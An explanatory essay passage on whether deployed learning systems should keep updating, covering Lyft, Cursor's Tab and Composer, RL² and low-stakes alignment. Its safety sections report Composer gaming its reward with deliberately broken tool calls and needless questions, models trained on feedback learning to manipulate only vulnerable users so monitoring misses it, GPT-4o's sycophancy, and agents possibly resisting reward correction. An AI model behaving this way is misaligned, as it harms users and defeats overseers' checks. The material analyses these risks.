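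The confidence level also applies to only one decision at a time. A company that releases a new policy every month, with a 5% risk each time, could have up to a 46% chance of at least one bad release in a year if the risks are independent. It can demand more certainty for each release, but then it needs more data. Like the bandit's guarantee, this one assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the recorded data.

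### Updating a copy instead

Most engineers would take the simpler precaution of training a copy and leaving the live weights unchanged. In a *shadow run*, the copy receives the same inputs as the live system, but writers don't see its outputs. Engineers can therefore find crashes, slow responses and obviously silly suggestions without exposing writers to them. They can't learn whether writers would have accepted the suggestions, because the writers never saw them.

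The next stage is a small release, for example to 1% of users. Suppose a faulty version lowers the acceptance rate from 30% to 25%. After 675 suggestions, the fall is three times its standard error, so engineers running a busy service would notice it very soon. If something is wrong, they restore the old weights, which is called a *rollback*. They also have to restore the optimiser's running averages, or the next update will carry over some of the faulty run. A rollback prevents further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. A small release can also easily miss rare problems. If a version does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 uses, there is a 93% chance that it won't happen in the first 675 uses.

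High-confidence policy improvement and staged releases both turn a live update back into an offline search with frequent releases. In the curvature example, the three bad steps and the 20 repair steps would all happen on the copy, and users would get only the result. Demski's objection no longer applies to those steps, however often the company releases a new version. Streaming reinforcement learning remains fully online because every update affects the next action. A conservative bandit also remains fully online, but it limits how much it can lose.

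The copying approach is still partly online. A bad version still affects people in the small release, and the live policy may have to explore to collect useful data. Gazi and colleagues describe this mixture as a cycle in which an algorithm learns during a deployment, researchers analyse the data, and a revised algorithm goes into the next deployment. Bozkurt and colleagues' method is closer to pure search. It uses a limited number of real interactions to tune several candidate policies, choosing whichever looks most promising to tune next, and is judged only by the best policy it finds.

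Copying also doesn't fix the long-term failures. A test before release can catch forgetting only if it covers the forgotten skill. If the network has lost its plasticity, new candidates will keep failing to improve, and rolling back to last week's version restores a network that has lost almost as much plasticity. The company then has to reset part of the network or retrain from fresh weights on its old and new data. Dohare and colleagues describe retraining from fresh weights as the most common way to take in large amounts of new data.

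For the text suggester, the copying approach has little drawback except some delay, and Elsayed and colleagues' methods would mainly be useful for learning on devices with too little memory to store experience. But a walking robot with a stuck leg, far from any workshop, has no second robot on which to try a new version and perhaps no connection to anyone who could test one. Its frozen policy now fails 94% of the time, so it can hardly get worse at walking. Running gradient descent directly on its live weights is therefore a reasonable gamble, provided that a fall won't break another leg.

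## Do fixed agents fall behind after release?

The walking robot with a stuck leg is an extreme case, because its frozen policy failed as soon as the leg jammed. Most released systems face slower changes, and some face hardly any. Researchers have used small artificial worlds to compare policies that stop learning with policies that continue, and a few companies have published results from products that learn in use.

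### A fixed world that the agent can't fully see

Continued learning can help even if the environment doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) compares agents that *converge* on one solution with agents that *track* whatever works best at the moment. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the experiments in more detail.

In the simpler one, an agent wanders at random over twenty squares, ten neighbouring black ones and ten neighbouring white ones. At each step it either moves to the next square or looks at the colour of the square it is on. Its task is to predict the probability of seeing black. It doesn't know which square it is on, and it can store only one number, $w$, which determines its prediction $y$:

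$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}},\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha(s-y).$$

The second formula is the update after each look, where $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white.

If the step size $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, $w$ settles at 0 and the agent predicts 50% forever, because half the squares are black. Koop scored each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the agent had given to the colour it then saw. A prediction of 50% always loses 0.69. Agents that kept a large step size lost much less, as the table shows. (The last column is a separate calculation, explained below.)

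| Chance of looking at each step | Best step size | Loss when tracking | Loss after converging | Loss of a frozen rule that remembers the last colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

With a step size as large as 8, $w$ mostly records the last colour, which is useful because neighbouring squares usually match. If $w$ starts at 0, one black square raises it to 4 and the prediction to 98%. A second black square barely changes $w$. A white square then lowers it to about −3.7 and the prediction to 2%.

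A frozen rule can use the same memory by storing the last colour and giving it a fixed probability. If the squares form a ring and the agent looks on 80% of steps, the colour changes between looks about 2% of the time. A rule that gives 98% to the last colour therefore has a loss of about 0.10, the same as the tracking agent. At the two lower rates of looking, the right probabilities are 94% and 87%, and the frozen rule does slightly better than the tracking agent.

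The experiment thus favoured adaptation by giving the converging agent no usable memory. Koop acknowledges that the task would be simple for an agent that could see its position, and solvable for one that could store more. The result still matters for agents that are this limited, but it doesn't show that the *weights* have to change.

The second experiment used Go on a 5 by 5 board. One program learned the value of small patterns of stones over many games and then played with those values fixed. The other started each game with no learned values. Before each move, it simulated games from the current position and learned which patterns were valuable there. It won most of the games and spent less time learning in total. In one position that Koop shows, Black has to play near the corner to make its stones safe, but the fixed program plays in the centre because a central stone is usually good.

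The simulated games used only computing time, so the winning program was running a search before each move, as AlphaGo later did. This is good evidence for adapting to the situation at hand when the rules are known, but weaker evidence for adapting when a program can learn only from what its users do. A third program, which combined lasting values with temporary ones, beat both of the others, so thorough preparation and adaptation during use also worked well together.

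### Hidden switches and a rusting joint

The hidden switches between versions in Abel and colleagues' ten-version world gave an advantage to the agent that kept learning. But a fixed program with more memory might also do well there. After learning a policy for each version, it could store all ten, notice from an unexpected wall or reward that the version had changed, and switch to the right policy without further learning.

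The rusting pendulum of Behdin and colleagues is closer to ordinary wear. Frozen copies of a policy got worse as the pendulum's joint stiffened. Friction grows roughly with the square of time, so halfway through the run it is only about a quarter of its final level. A copy saved early has therefore trained on a much looser joint than the one it later has to move. Behdin and colleagues add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap between the frozen and learning agents.

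The agent can't observe the friction directly, but two successive observations are enough to work it out. If $\omega_t$ is the rod's speed, $\Delta t$ the length of a step, and $G_t$ the acceleration that gravity and the motor would produce without friction, the friction coefficient is

$$b_t=\frac{G_t-(\omega_{t+1}-\omega_t)/\Delta t}{\omega_t}.$$

For example, if the rod should accelerate by 10 units but accelerates by only 7 while moving at a speed of 3, the coefficient is $(10-7)/3=1$. A policy with frozen weights could therefore push harder on a stiff joint if it received the previous step as an extra input and engineers had trained it on stiff joints. The frozen copies did not receive that input and were not trained on stiff joints.

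### Matching drivers at Lyft

Commercial systems provide evidence from conditions that researchers didn't design to prove a point. The ride-hailing company Lyft matches riders with drivers hundreds of millions of times a year. In 2021 it introduced a matching program that keeps learning while in use, which Behdin and colleagues describe as the first documented case in the industry.

A match affects later ones because it moves the driver. Suppose a driver could take either a \$12 ride to a quiet suburb, where they will probably earn another \$5, or a \$10 ride to the station, where they will probably earn another \$9. The station ride is worth more, at \$19 against \$17. But if a concert is about to end in the suburb and later earnings there rise to \$15, the suburban ride is worth \$27. Lyft's program keeps updating its estimates of later earnings from the results of recent matches.

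An ordinary A/B test, which gives each version of a program to a random half of the users, would be misleading here. Both halves would share the same cars, so if the new program sent the nearest cars to its own riders, the other riders would wait longer and the new program would look better than it was. Lyft used *switchback* tests instead, in which a whole market alternates between the two programs from one period to the next.

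Lyft estimated that the new program let drivers complete millions more rides a year and brought in over \$30 million a year in additional revenue. Lyft also reported that riders waited less and drivers spent more of their time on trips. At 200 million matches a year, \$30 million comes to 15 cents a match, so Lyft needed large tests to measure the gain.

Lyft compared the new program with its previous way of matching. According to Behdin and colleagues, Lyft's team attributes the improvement to the program's ability to adapt. But the new program also differed in what it estimated, namely how much a driver would earn after the ride. Separating the two effects would have required testing a version with the same kind of estimates, fixed for each neighbourhood and hour of the week. That version would have handled an ordinary Friday evening but missed the concert.

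### Cursor's two models

Cursor updates its suggestion model, Tab, many times a day. Jain reports that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are again company figures, and Jain does not describe the previous model's training or a randomised test.

ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a software vendor's summary of the case, points out that a model can raise its acceptance rate just by showing fewer suggestions. But this effect is limited. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. If the new model dropped 21 that users would have rejected and changed nothing else, the acceptance rate would be $30/79$, or 38%. That is a relative increase of 27%, slightly less than Cursor reported. To get this close to the limit only by showing fewer suggestions, the model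 would have to drop almost none that users wanted. If users were doing similar work in both periods, some of the remaining suggestions had probably improved too.

Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before, but were interrupted less often. In the example, the number of rejected suggestions falls by about 30%.

This is good evidence that users' responses are useful training data. It doesn't show how quickly a model falls behind once training stops, because the older model had been trained differently from the start. Cursor could find out by freezing a copy of the new model and serving it to a small share of users. If the copy still did as well as the updated model after six months, most of the benefit would have come from training on the right data once.

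In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks by editing files and running commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

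They train on real use mainly because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. This would be a good reason even if programmers never changed their habits, so it supports learning from users, but not necessarily continuing to learn forever.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or describe the control group, which presumably used an earlier version of the same model. If 80 of every 100 edits had stayed in the code before, about 82 would stay now, which is a modest gain but a valuable one for a product with so many users.

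### How Composer gamed its reward

Training on real users also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

When examples with broken calls were discarded, the model had an incentive to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a task 20% of the time. An honest attempt earns $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ on average. A discarded example doesn't change the weights, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0, which is better than −0.6. Cursor removed the incentive by counting broken calls as failures.

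The second trick was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on edits, so Composer could avoid the risk of a bad one by asking the user to clarify the request. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never scored unnecessary questions lower than risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Tab's reward is designed to let the model avoid a penalty by making no suggestion. Tab users often want no suggestion, whereas Composer users have asked for code.

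Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because users who need working code will object, whereas a simulator records a high score. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing. It is less convincing for the questions, since each one could look reasonable on its own and Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. A frozen Composer would have kept any existing bad habits but wouldn't have developed new ones between releases.

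### From yearly retraining to an update at every step

Each version of Tab or Composer has fixed weights while it is in use. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so each version handles 25 to 33 million before the next one replaces it. Cursor's models are therefore an example of very frequent retraining, and they differ only in degree from a model retrained once a year.

| When the weights change | Example | Updates a year |
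|---|---|---|
| Never after release | OpenAI Five | 0 |
| Once a year | A sales forecast refitted every January | 1 |
| Every few months | Most language models, according to Jain | A few |
| About every five hours | Composer | Up to 1,750 |
| Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Tab | Up to 4,400–5,800 |
| At every step | The learning agent on the rusting pendulum | One for each action |

Lyft's program belongs near the bottom, because it updates its estimates as results come in.

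Tab and Composer are both online in Demski's sense. However, a new version of Composer that fails Cursor's tests affects no users, so Composer's training also includes a small offline search every five hours.

A system can also learn at two speeds, as in the cycle of live learning and slower redesign that Gazi and colleagues describe. The redesign can add a sensor or change the definition of success. More frequent weight updates can't do either, because they keep the same inputs and reward.

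How often a system needs to update depends on how fast its world changes. In the ten-version world, which changes once every 1,000 steps on average, the chance that the version stays the same for 100 steps is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps it is 37%, and for 10,000 steps about one in 22,000. An agent that retrained every 10,000 steps would nearly always be using an outdated policy, while one that retrained every 100 steps would lose much less. By the same reasoning, a system that uses a programming library with a new version every three months has little need to update every two hours.

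Cursor releases a new model every two hours for a different reason, because its training method needs data generated with the current weights. Behdin and colleagues point out that this requirement comes from Cursor's choice of algorithm, not from the environment. The two-hour cycle therefore isn't evidence that a two-hour-old model is noticeably worse. A method that could train on older data might do equally well with daily releases.

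Retraining also doesn't help much if most of the data are out of date. Suppose writers accepted a phrase 10% of the time for eleven months and 50% of the time in the twelfth, after a change of fashion. A text suggester retrained on the whole year, with equal data from each month, would estimate the acceptance rate at about 13%. If it showed only phrases with an estimated rate above 25%, it would never show this one, although writers would now accept it half the time.

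Lanzillotta and colleagues tested learning from a window of recent tasks, a compromise between keeping all past tasks and starting afresh on each one. In a controlled test with gradual change, it did better than either extreme. A company that retrains every month therefore has to decide how much history to use, and choosing well may matter more than switching to weekly updates.

### Frozen weights that still adapt

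The best argument against constant updates is that a policy can change its behaviour without changing its weights. When the commuter's journey time alternated in 60-day blocks, the predictor that kept adjusting its one number had an average error of about 1.7 minutes. The fixed rule "predict yesterday's time" also stores only one number, but it is wrong by 10 minutes on the first day of each block and right on the other 59, so its average error is about 0.17 minutes.

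Somebody who knew the pattern had to write that rule. Reinforcement learning can also discover such rules, as Duan, Schulman and colleagues showed in *RL²* (2016). They used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its *hidden state* from one step to the next. Training works like this:

1. The program picks a task at random, such as a maze with a new layout, and clears the hidden state.
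2. The network plays an episode. At each step it receives the current observation, its previous action and the resulting reward, and it updates the hidden state.
3. It plays further episodes of the same task without clearing the hidden state, so it can use what it found out earlier.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all these episodes, and the process starts again with new tasks.

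In symbols, the hidden state changes by

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $\theta$ stands for the weights. After release, $\theta$ stays fixed and only $h$ changes.

The reward from the first episode counts too, so the network has to learn when exploration is worth the lost reward. RL² therefore uses an offline search to produce an agent that does well by the online standard. Training can take millions of bad episodes, but the finished network may need only one or two attempts to adapt to a new maze.

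Suppose each task is a pair of slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and the network gets ten pulls. A policy without memory wins 5 on average. A trained network could learn to repeat a choice that paid and switch after one that didn't, which wins 9.5 on average because only the first pull is a guess.

It could also learn to identify the better machine on the first pull and stay with it forever. This rule also wins 9.5 pulls on average, so training rewards both rules equally. But if the machines swap payouts after the fifth pull, the first rule loses one more pull and wins 8.5 on average, while the second loses all the remaining pulls and wins 4.5. A frozen policy with memory can adapt only in ways that its training rewarded, and this training gave no extra reward for being able to handle a swap.

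In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the trained networks performed nearly as well as human-designed strategies on new slot-machine problems and small decision problems. The method also worked on mazes presented to the network as simulated camera images. The test tasks were new but came from the same family as the training tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that a frozen network can learn during use, but not that it can cope with something its designers didn't expect.

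As with language models, whether such a network has stopped learning depends on which policies count as basic. The practical disagreement is about how much a memory can hold and which kinds of adaptation it can be trained for.

Behdin and colleagues accept that adaptation through context can in principle count as continual learning, but they doubt that it is enough over a long period, because training covers only a limited range of conditions. They also call it an open question whether an agent with a limited context can explore properly and work out which of its actions led to a reward.

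### Stored notes and new weights

A language model's context is the text it can read while it produces an answer. If the text suggester recorded 200 suggestions a day, each taking 50 tokens including the writer's response, it would fill a context of 200,000 tokens in 20 days. The suggester could instead keep a short note, such as "this writer removes exclamation marks", and read it before every suggestion. This would also give each writer a personal version without a separate set of weights, which is part of what Javed wants from agents that keep learning.

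In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a frozen language model keep a file of notes, containing useful strategies and code, which it read before each problem and revised afterwards. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99%. The model wrote a Python program to solve the puzzle and then reused it. This is an ideal case for notes, because one program solves every puzzle and the model already knew how to write it.

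Other researchers have tried to put new knowledge into the weights after the main training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model read a passage, write its own training material about it, and update its weights. The model then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning had taught it to write more useful material. But as the model was updated on more passages, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

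A file of notes avoids this kind of forgetting, because a new note doesn't alter the old ones. It can still fail if the model doesn't find the right note or applies it in the wrong place. Neither study followed a system through months of real use, so they don't show which method would keep a product up to date for longer.

For the text suggester, the choice probably depends on what it has to learn. A ban on exclamation marks fits into one line of notes and can take effect with the next suggestion, whereas a weight update might need hundreds of rejected suggestions first. Recognising that a writer is thinking and doesn't want to be interrupted is much harder to explain in writing, so a page of notes would be a poor substitute for training. Cursor trained a similar skill into Tab's weights with data from millions of accepted and rejected suggestions.

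## Is a system that keeps learning less safe than a fixed one?

Training on millions of user responses can teach a program a skill that nobody could write down, but it can also teach unwanted behaviour. Composer, for example, learned to avoid bad rewards by asking unnecessary questions. A system that learns while in use may also get temporarily worse or try something dangerous, but those are failures of competence. It is a separate problem when a system becomes very competent at something its owners didn't intend, and the people responsible need a way to detect this.

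### How long a test result lasts

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge the main argument for freezing a policy, which is that test results apply only to the weights that engineers tested.

Old test results remain partly useful after an update. Suppose the text suggester has completed 3,000 trials without a serious failure, so its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and an update then changes one in a thousand of its outputs. Even if every changed output were a serious failure, the rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. But after 12 such updates, a day's worth at Cursor's pace, the old test shows only that the rate is probably below about 1.3%, and after a week, below 8.5%. Real updates are very unlikely to be that bad, but the old test can't rule it out.

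Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safer, because the world changes around it. The policy either degrades, perhaps dangerously, or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They are right that a test result depends on the conditions as well as the weights, so a frozen system can fail a safety test that it once passed. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes several ways in which conditions can drift. If writers start using the suggester for poems, its inputs change, and the company can often detect this from what people write. If a common greeting becomes offensive, the inputs look the same but the right output is different, so somebody has to judge the suggestions afresh. Safety standards can also change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

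Both kinds of system need retesting, but different things can go wrong between tests. A fixed text suggester offers stale phrases once it is outdated, and a fixed controller misses its target when its robot arm wears, which may injure someone. Neither system develops new ways of earning reward, because reward no longer changes its weights, though it may have learned a bad goal in training that only shows in a new situation. A system that keeps learning can find a new way of earning reward at any time, and its usual performance figures may go up when it does.

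Behdin and colleagues concede part of this in their practical advice. They tell developers to monitor a learner continually and to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. A fallback policy is useful because somebody has tested it and the learner hasn't changed it. They also quote Lyft's team, who wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

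Their suggestion that a continual learner could adapt to new safety laws without retraining from scratch is less convincing, because somebody would still have to write each new law into the learner's reward.

### When further training corrects mistakes

A frozen system repeats its mistakes for as long as it stays in use. If a suggester makes a harmful suggestion once in a million requests and handles 400 million requests a day, it makes 400 harmful suggestions every day. A learner could correct the fault within hours. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano works out when this kind of correction would be enough. (*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.)

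He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources before people can correct them. Under these conditions, a change in the world does limited damage. The system behaves badly for a while, trains on the new cases and improves.

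Christiano makes the argument precise with a quantity $U_t(y)$, the total value people can expect if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves well ever after. If $y_t$ is the actual output and $y_t^*$ is the output of an aligned model, the total loss is

$$\sum_{t}\left[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\right].$$

"Behaving well ever after" means giving the aligned output at the next step, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$. The middle terms of the sum cancel, leaving the value of perfect behaviour from the start minus the value people actually got. This difference is the bandit's cumulative regret, with an aligned model in place of the best arm.

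His goal is to keep the total loss below a constant times $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, $k$ is the delay, in decisions, before the system has learned from its data, and $T$ is the number of decisions. Because $\sqrt T$ grows more slowly than $T$, this limit implies a limit on the average loss per decision that shrinks over time.

The formula gives a rough idea of the benefit of frequent updates. Suppose each version of a system counts as one decision and learns from everything its predecessor did, so that $k=1$. With $n$ versions a year, the bound is then $\sqrt n/n$ of the worst possible loss for the year, ignoring the constant. But more frequent updates leave less time to test each version. The last column of the table assumes that the company can run 36,000 trials a day and that every version passes all its trials. A version's failure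 rate is then probably below 3 divided by the number of trials it passed.

| New version | Versions a year | Share of the worst loss that the bound allows | Failure rate that testing can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 12 | 29% | 1 in 365,000 |
| Every day | 365 | 5% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Every two hours | 4,380 | 1.5% | 1 in 1,000 |

Faster updates limit the damage from mistakes that lower the reward, but they leave less time to look for mistakes that don't lower it. Those mistakes can persist through any number of updates.

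Christiano's argument therefore depends on a good objective, as he acknowledges. He first assumes that developers can compute $U_t$ exactly, then admits that they can't, since some consequences take years to appear. His argument also depends on gradient descent continuing to adapt. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this kind for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but not for neural networks. Christiano expected networks to behave similarly, but was prepared to change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. The loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues measured is evidence against his expectation, at least for systems that are never retrained from fresh weights.

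The condition on stakes is even more demanding. If one decision could destroy half of everything people care about, the bound would soon exceed the total and guarantee nothing. Christiano isolates the low-stakes case to study how to choose an objective, and leaves catastrophes as the other part of the problem. He doesn't claim that real AI systems are low-stakes. He also warns that things can go badly wrong over thousands of steps that people don't understand, even if no single step matters much.

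One commenter on the post later argued that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem, but experience with rewards from users gives some reason to doubt this.

### What systems learn from their users

A recommendation system can improve its score by changing its users' preferences in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the learner does not act on it.

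For example, a suggester that learns only from the immediate response to each suggestion gets no credit for changing how people will write next month. But its developers may give it that credit by accident. Suppose a company tries two versions on separate groups of writers for four months:

| Version | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which follows the writer's style | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
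| B, which encourages stock phrases | 28% | 30% | 32% | 34% | 31% |

Version B starts out worse, but its writers then become more predictable. If the company keeps the version with the better four-month average, it selects for an influence on writers that training on single responses did not account for. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues found in small artificial tests that adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts the learner according to its results, could make a system exploit a previously hidden incentive.

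A frozen version B would still change how people write. Freezing only stops it from learning that this is rewarded, and the company can produce the same effect as that learning by choosing between versions. Krueger and colleagues do see an advantage in thinking about incentives, because designers can discourage a whole class of strategies by keeping an incentive hidden, without having to predict each strategy.

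Users also differ in how easily they can be influenced. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

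Ordinary monitoring might miss a system that learns to manipulate only vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and an honest answer gets a thumbs-up half the time. A manipulative answer gets one 90% of the time from vulnerable users and 20% of the time from the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating from 50% to about 21%, which the company would notice. Manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise the average to 50.8%, which looks like a slight improvement. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

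Williams and Carroll found that adding more safety training, or using a second language model to filter bad answers out of the training data, helped in some of their settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

The study's users were simulated, so it can't show how often models in a real product would learn to manipulate people. The simulation also meant that the models learned to manipulate before any release, so freezing their weights afterwards would have preserved the skill. The danger came from a reward that manipulation can raise, and a developer can use such a reward to train either a fixed system or one that keeps learning. If a system keeps learning after release, its new behaviour also takes effect before anyone has had a chance to check for it.

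### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the same problem reached the public in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

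OpenAI had followed the train-then-fix pattern. It trained a candidate, ran its usual tests, and tried the model on a small number of users. The results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

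The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the flattery. This gave a flattering model an advantage. A test that uses the same measure as the training reward gives little independent information, however many people take part.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. They could restore it because it still existed and they knew how it behaved. If every user had had a separate copy that changed after each conversation, OpenAI would have had to find a good earlier state for each one.

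The case doesn't support Christiano's hope that further training will correct the mistakes. More training on the same ratings would have made the model even more agreeable. People corrected the problem using information that the reward didn't contain. But the case is also evidence against the view that testing a fixed version is enough, because OpenAI's tests missed a fault that became obvious within two days of ordinary use.

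### Will a trained system want reward?

Many warnings about agents that tamper with their reward assume that the agent is still learning. If a cleaning robot presses the button its trainer uses to reward it, it receives reward, and the next update makes it press the button more often. If the trainer has frozen the robot's weights, pressing the button doesn't change them. The frozen robot might still press the button, but only if its training had already given it a reason to.

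In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that training usually won't produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In policy gradient methods, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces an action, as in the formula for Cursor's model. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it has mostly been working out where the rubbish and the bin are, so training strengthens those habits. Training doesn't teach the robot to press a button that gives reward directly, because it has never pressed one.

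Turner answers the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot's goal is always the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make this their main aim. Turner adds that a clever robot that already cared about tidiness would avoid the button, since pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer tidied up.

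The argument is weaker if the robot might press the button by accident, which becomes more likely the longer it trains. With one accidental press per million decisions, the robot has a 0.1% chance of pressing the button within its first 1,000 decisions. At 20 decisions a second, it makes ten million in less than six days and would press the button about ten times, unless training had made such accidents rarer. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the effects of pressing it. A developer who freezes the robot needs this precaution only during training, while the owner of a robot that keeps learning has to maintain it permanently or trust that the robot's aims have settled.

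Christiano was sceptical in the discussion below the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour the first approach. Limited exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden argued that this condition might fail when people rate a model's answers, because the model can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

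GPT-4o's flattery resembles Finnveden's case more than Turner's robot, because even in ordinary conversations, and not just in a rare act of tampering, the ratings differed from what was good for users. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that had picked up a habit of flattery could have given the same answers as one that was seeking high ratings.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, took a position between the two. He thinks agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If reward and success go together early in training, an agent may come to want success, reward or both, and he thinks it's generally hard to predict which. An agent that wants success may avoid experiments that would change its mind, just as a sensible agent doesn't drop an anvil on its head to see what happens. Richard Ngo thought the essay had a useful insight but stated it far too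 strongly.

Turner later added a note saying that his essay addresses "model-free" policy gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of the world. Sutton and colleagues want to build agents that do plan with such a model, so the essay is less reassuring about those agents.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent's reward could combine measurements from the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep, and that feedback from people could adjust the combination. People would correct a bad reward before it did too much damage. Byrnes objected in 2025 that this leaves the alignment problem unsolved, because a capable agent could influence the people who give the feedback, or foresee the correction and try to prevent it. Silver and Sutton are in effect assuming low stakes, since their remedy works only if people can correct the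 reward before it does serious harm. Byrnes doubts that people could do this with the superhuman agents Silver and Sutton predict.

Freezing such an agent's weights would stop tampering from reinforcing itself, but would leave any aim the agent had already acquired. The agent might also still receive reward. The networks in RL², for instance, take the latest reward as an input and were trained to increase it, so they could keep pursuing it with fixed weights. Products like Composer fall between fixed systems and ones that keep learning. Good ratings don't change a released version, but whatever behaviour earned them becomes more common in the next one.

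### Wrong rewards and a fixed log

An agent that learns from a log can't tamper with anything while it trains, and it may also be insensitive to mistakes in the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that offline methods often produced safe policies that performed well even when the rewards were completely wrong, such as zero everywhere or the true rewards with the sign reversed.

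The explanation is that these methods are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Suppose we take a log of a simulated robot walking for long stretches without falling, and replace every reward with 0. A pessimistic learner might value anything unfamiliar at −1. Continuing to walk scores 0 because it keeps the robot in familiar situations, while leaning too far scores −1 because it leads to situations that aren't in the log. The learner therefore keeps the robot upright, although the rewards contain no information about walking. If the log also contained thousands of falls, falling would be familiar too, and the learner would have no reason to avoid it.

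Li calls this incentive to stay close to the data a survival instinct and proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a learner can learn a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward within a given class. Learners that collect their own data are much more sensitive to the reward.

Some people blame online learning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, for the famous cases of agents gaming their rewards. Others object that fixed-dataset methods are robust only because they try nothing new, and that developers want future systems to do things nobody has done before. Defenders of these methods reply that the policies they produce do more than copy the data. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop continuously from data in which many attempts ended in a fall. The critics consider this a small extension at the edge of the data.

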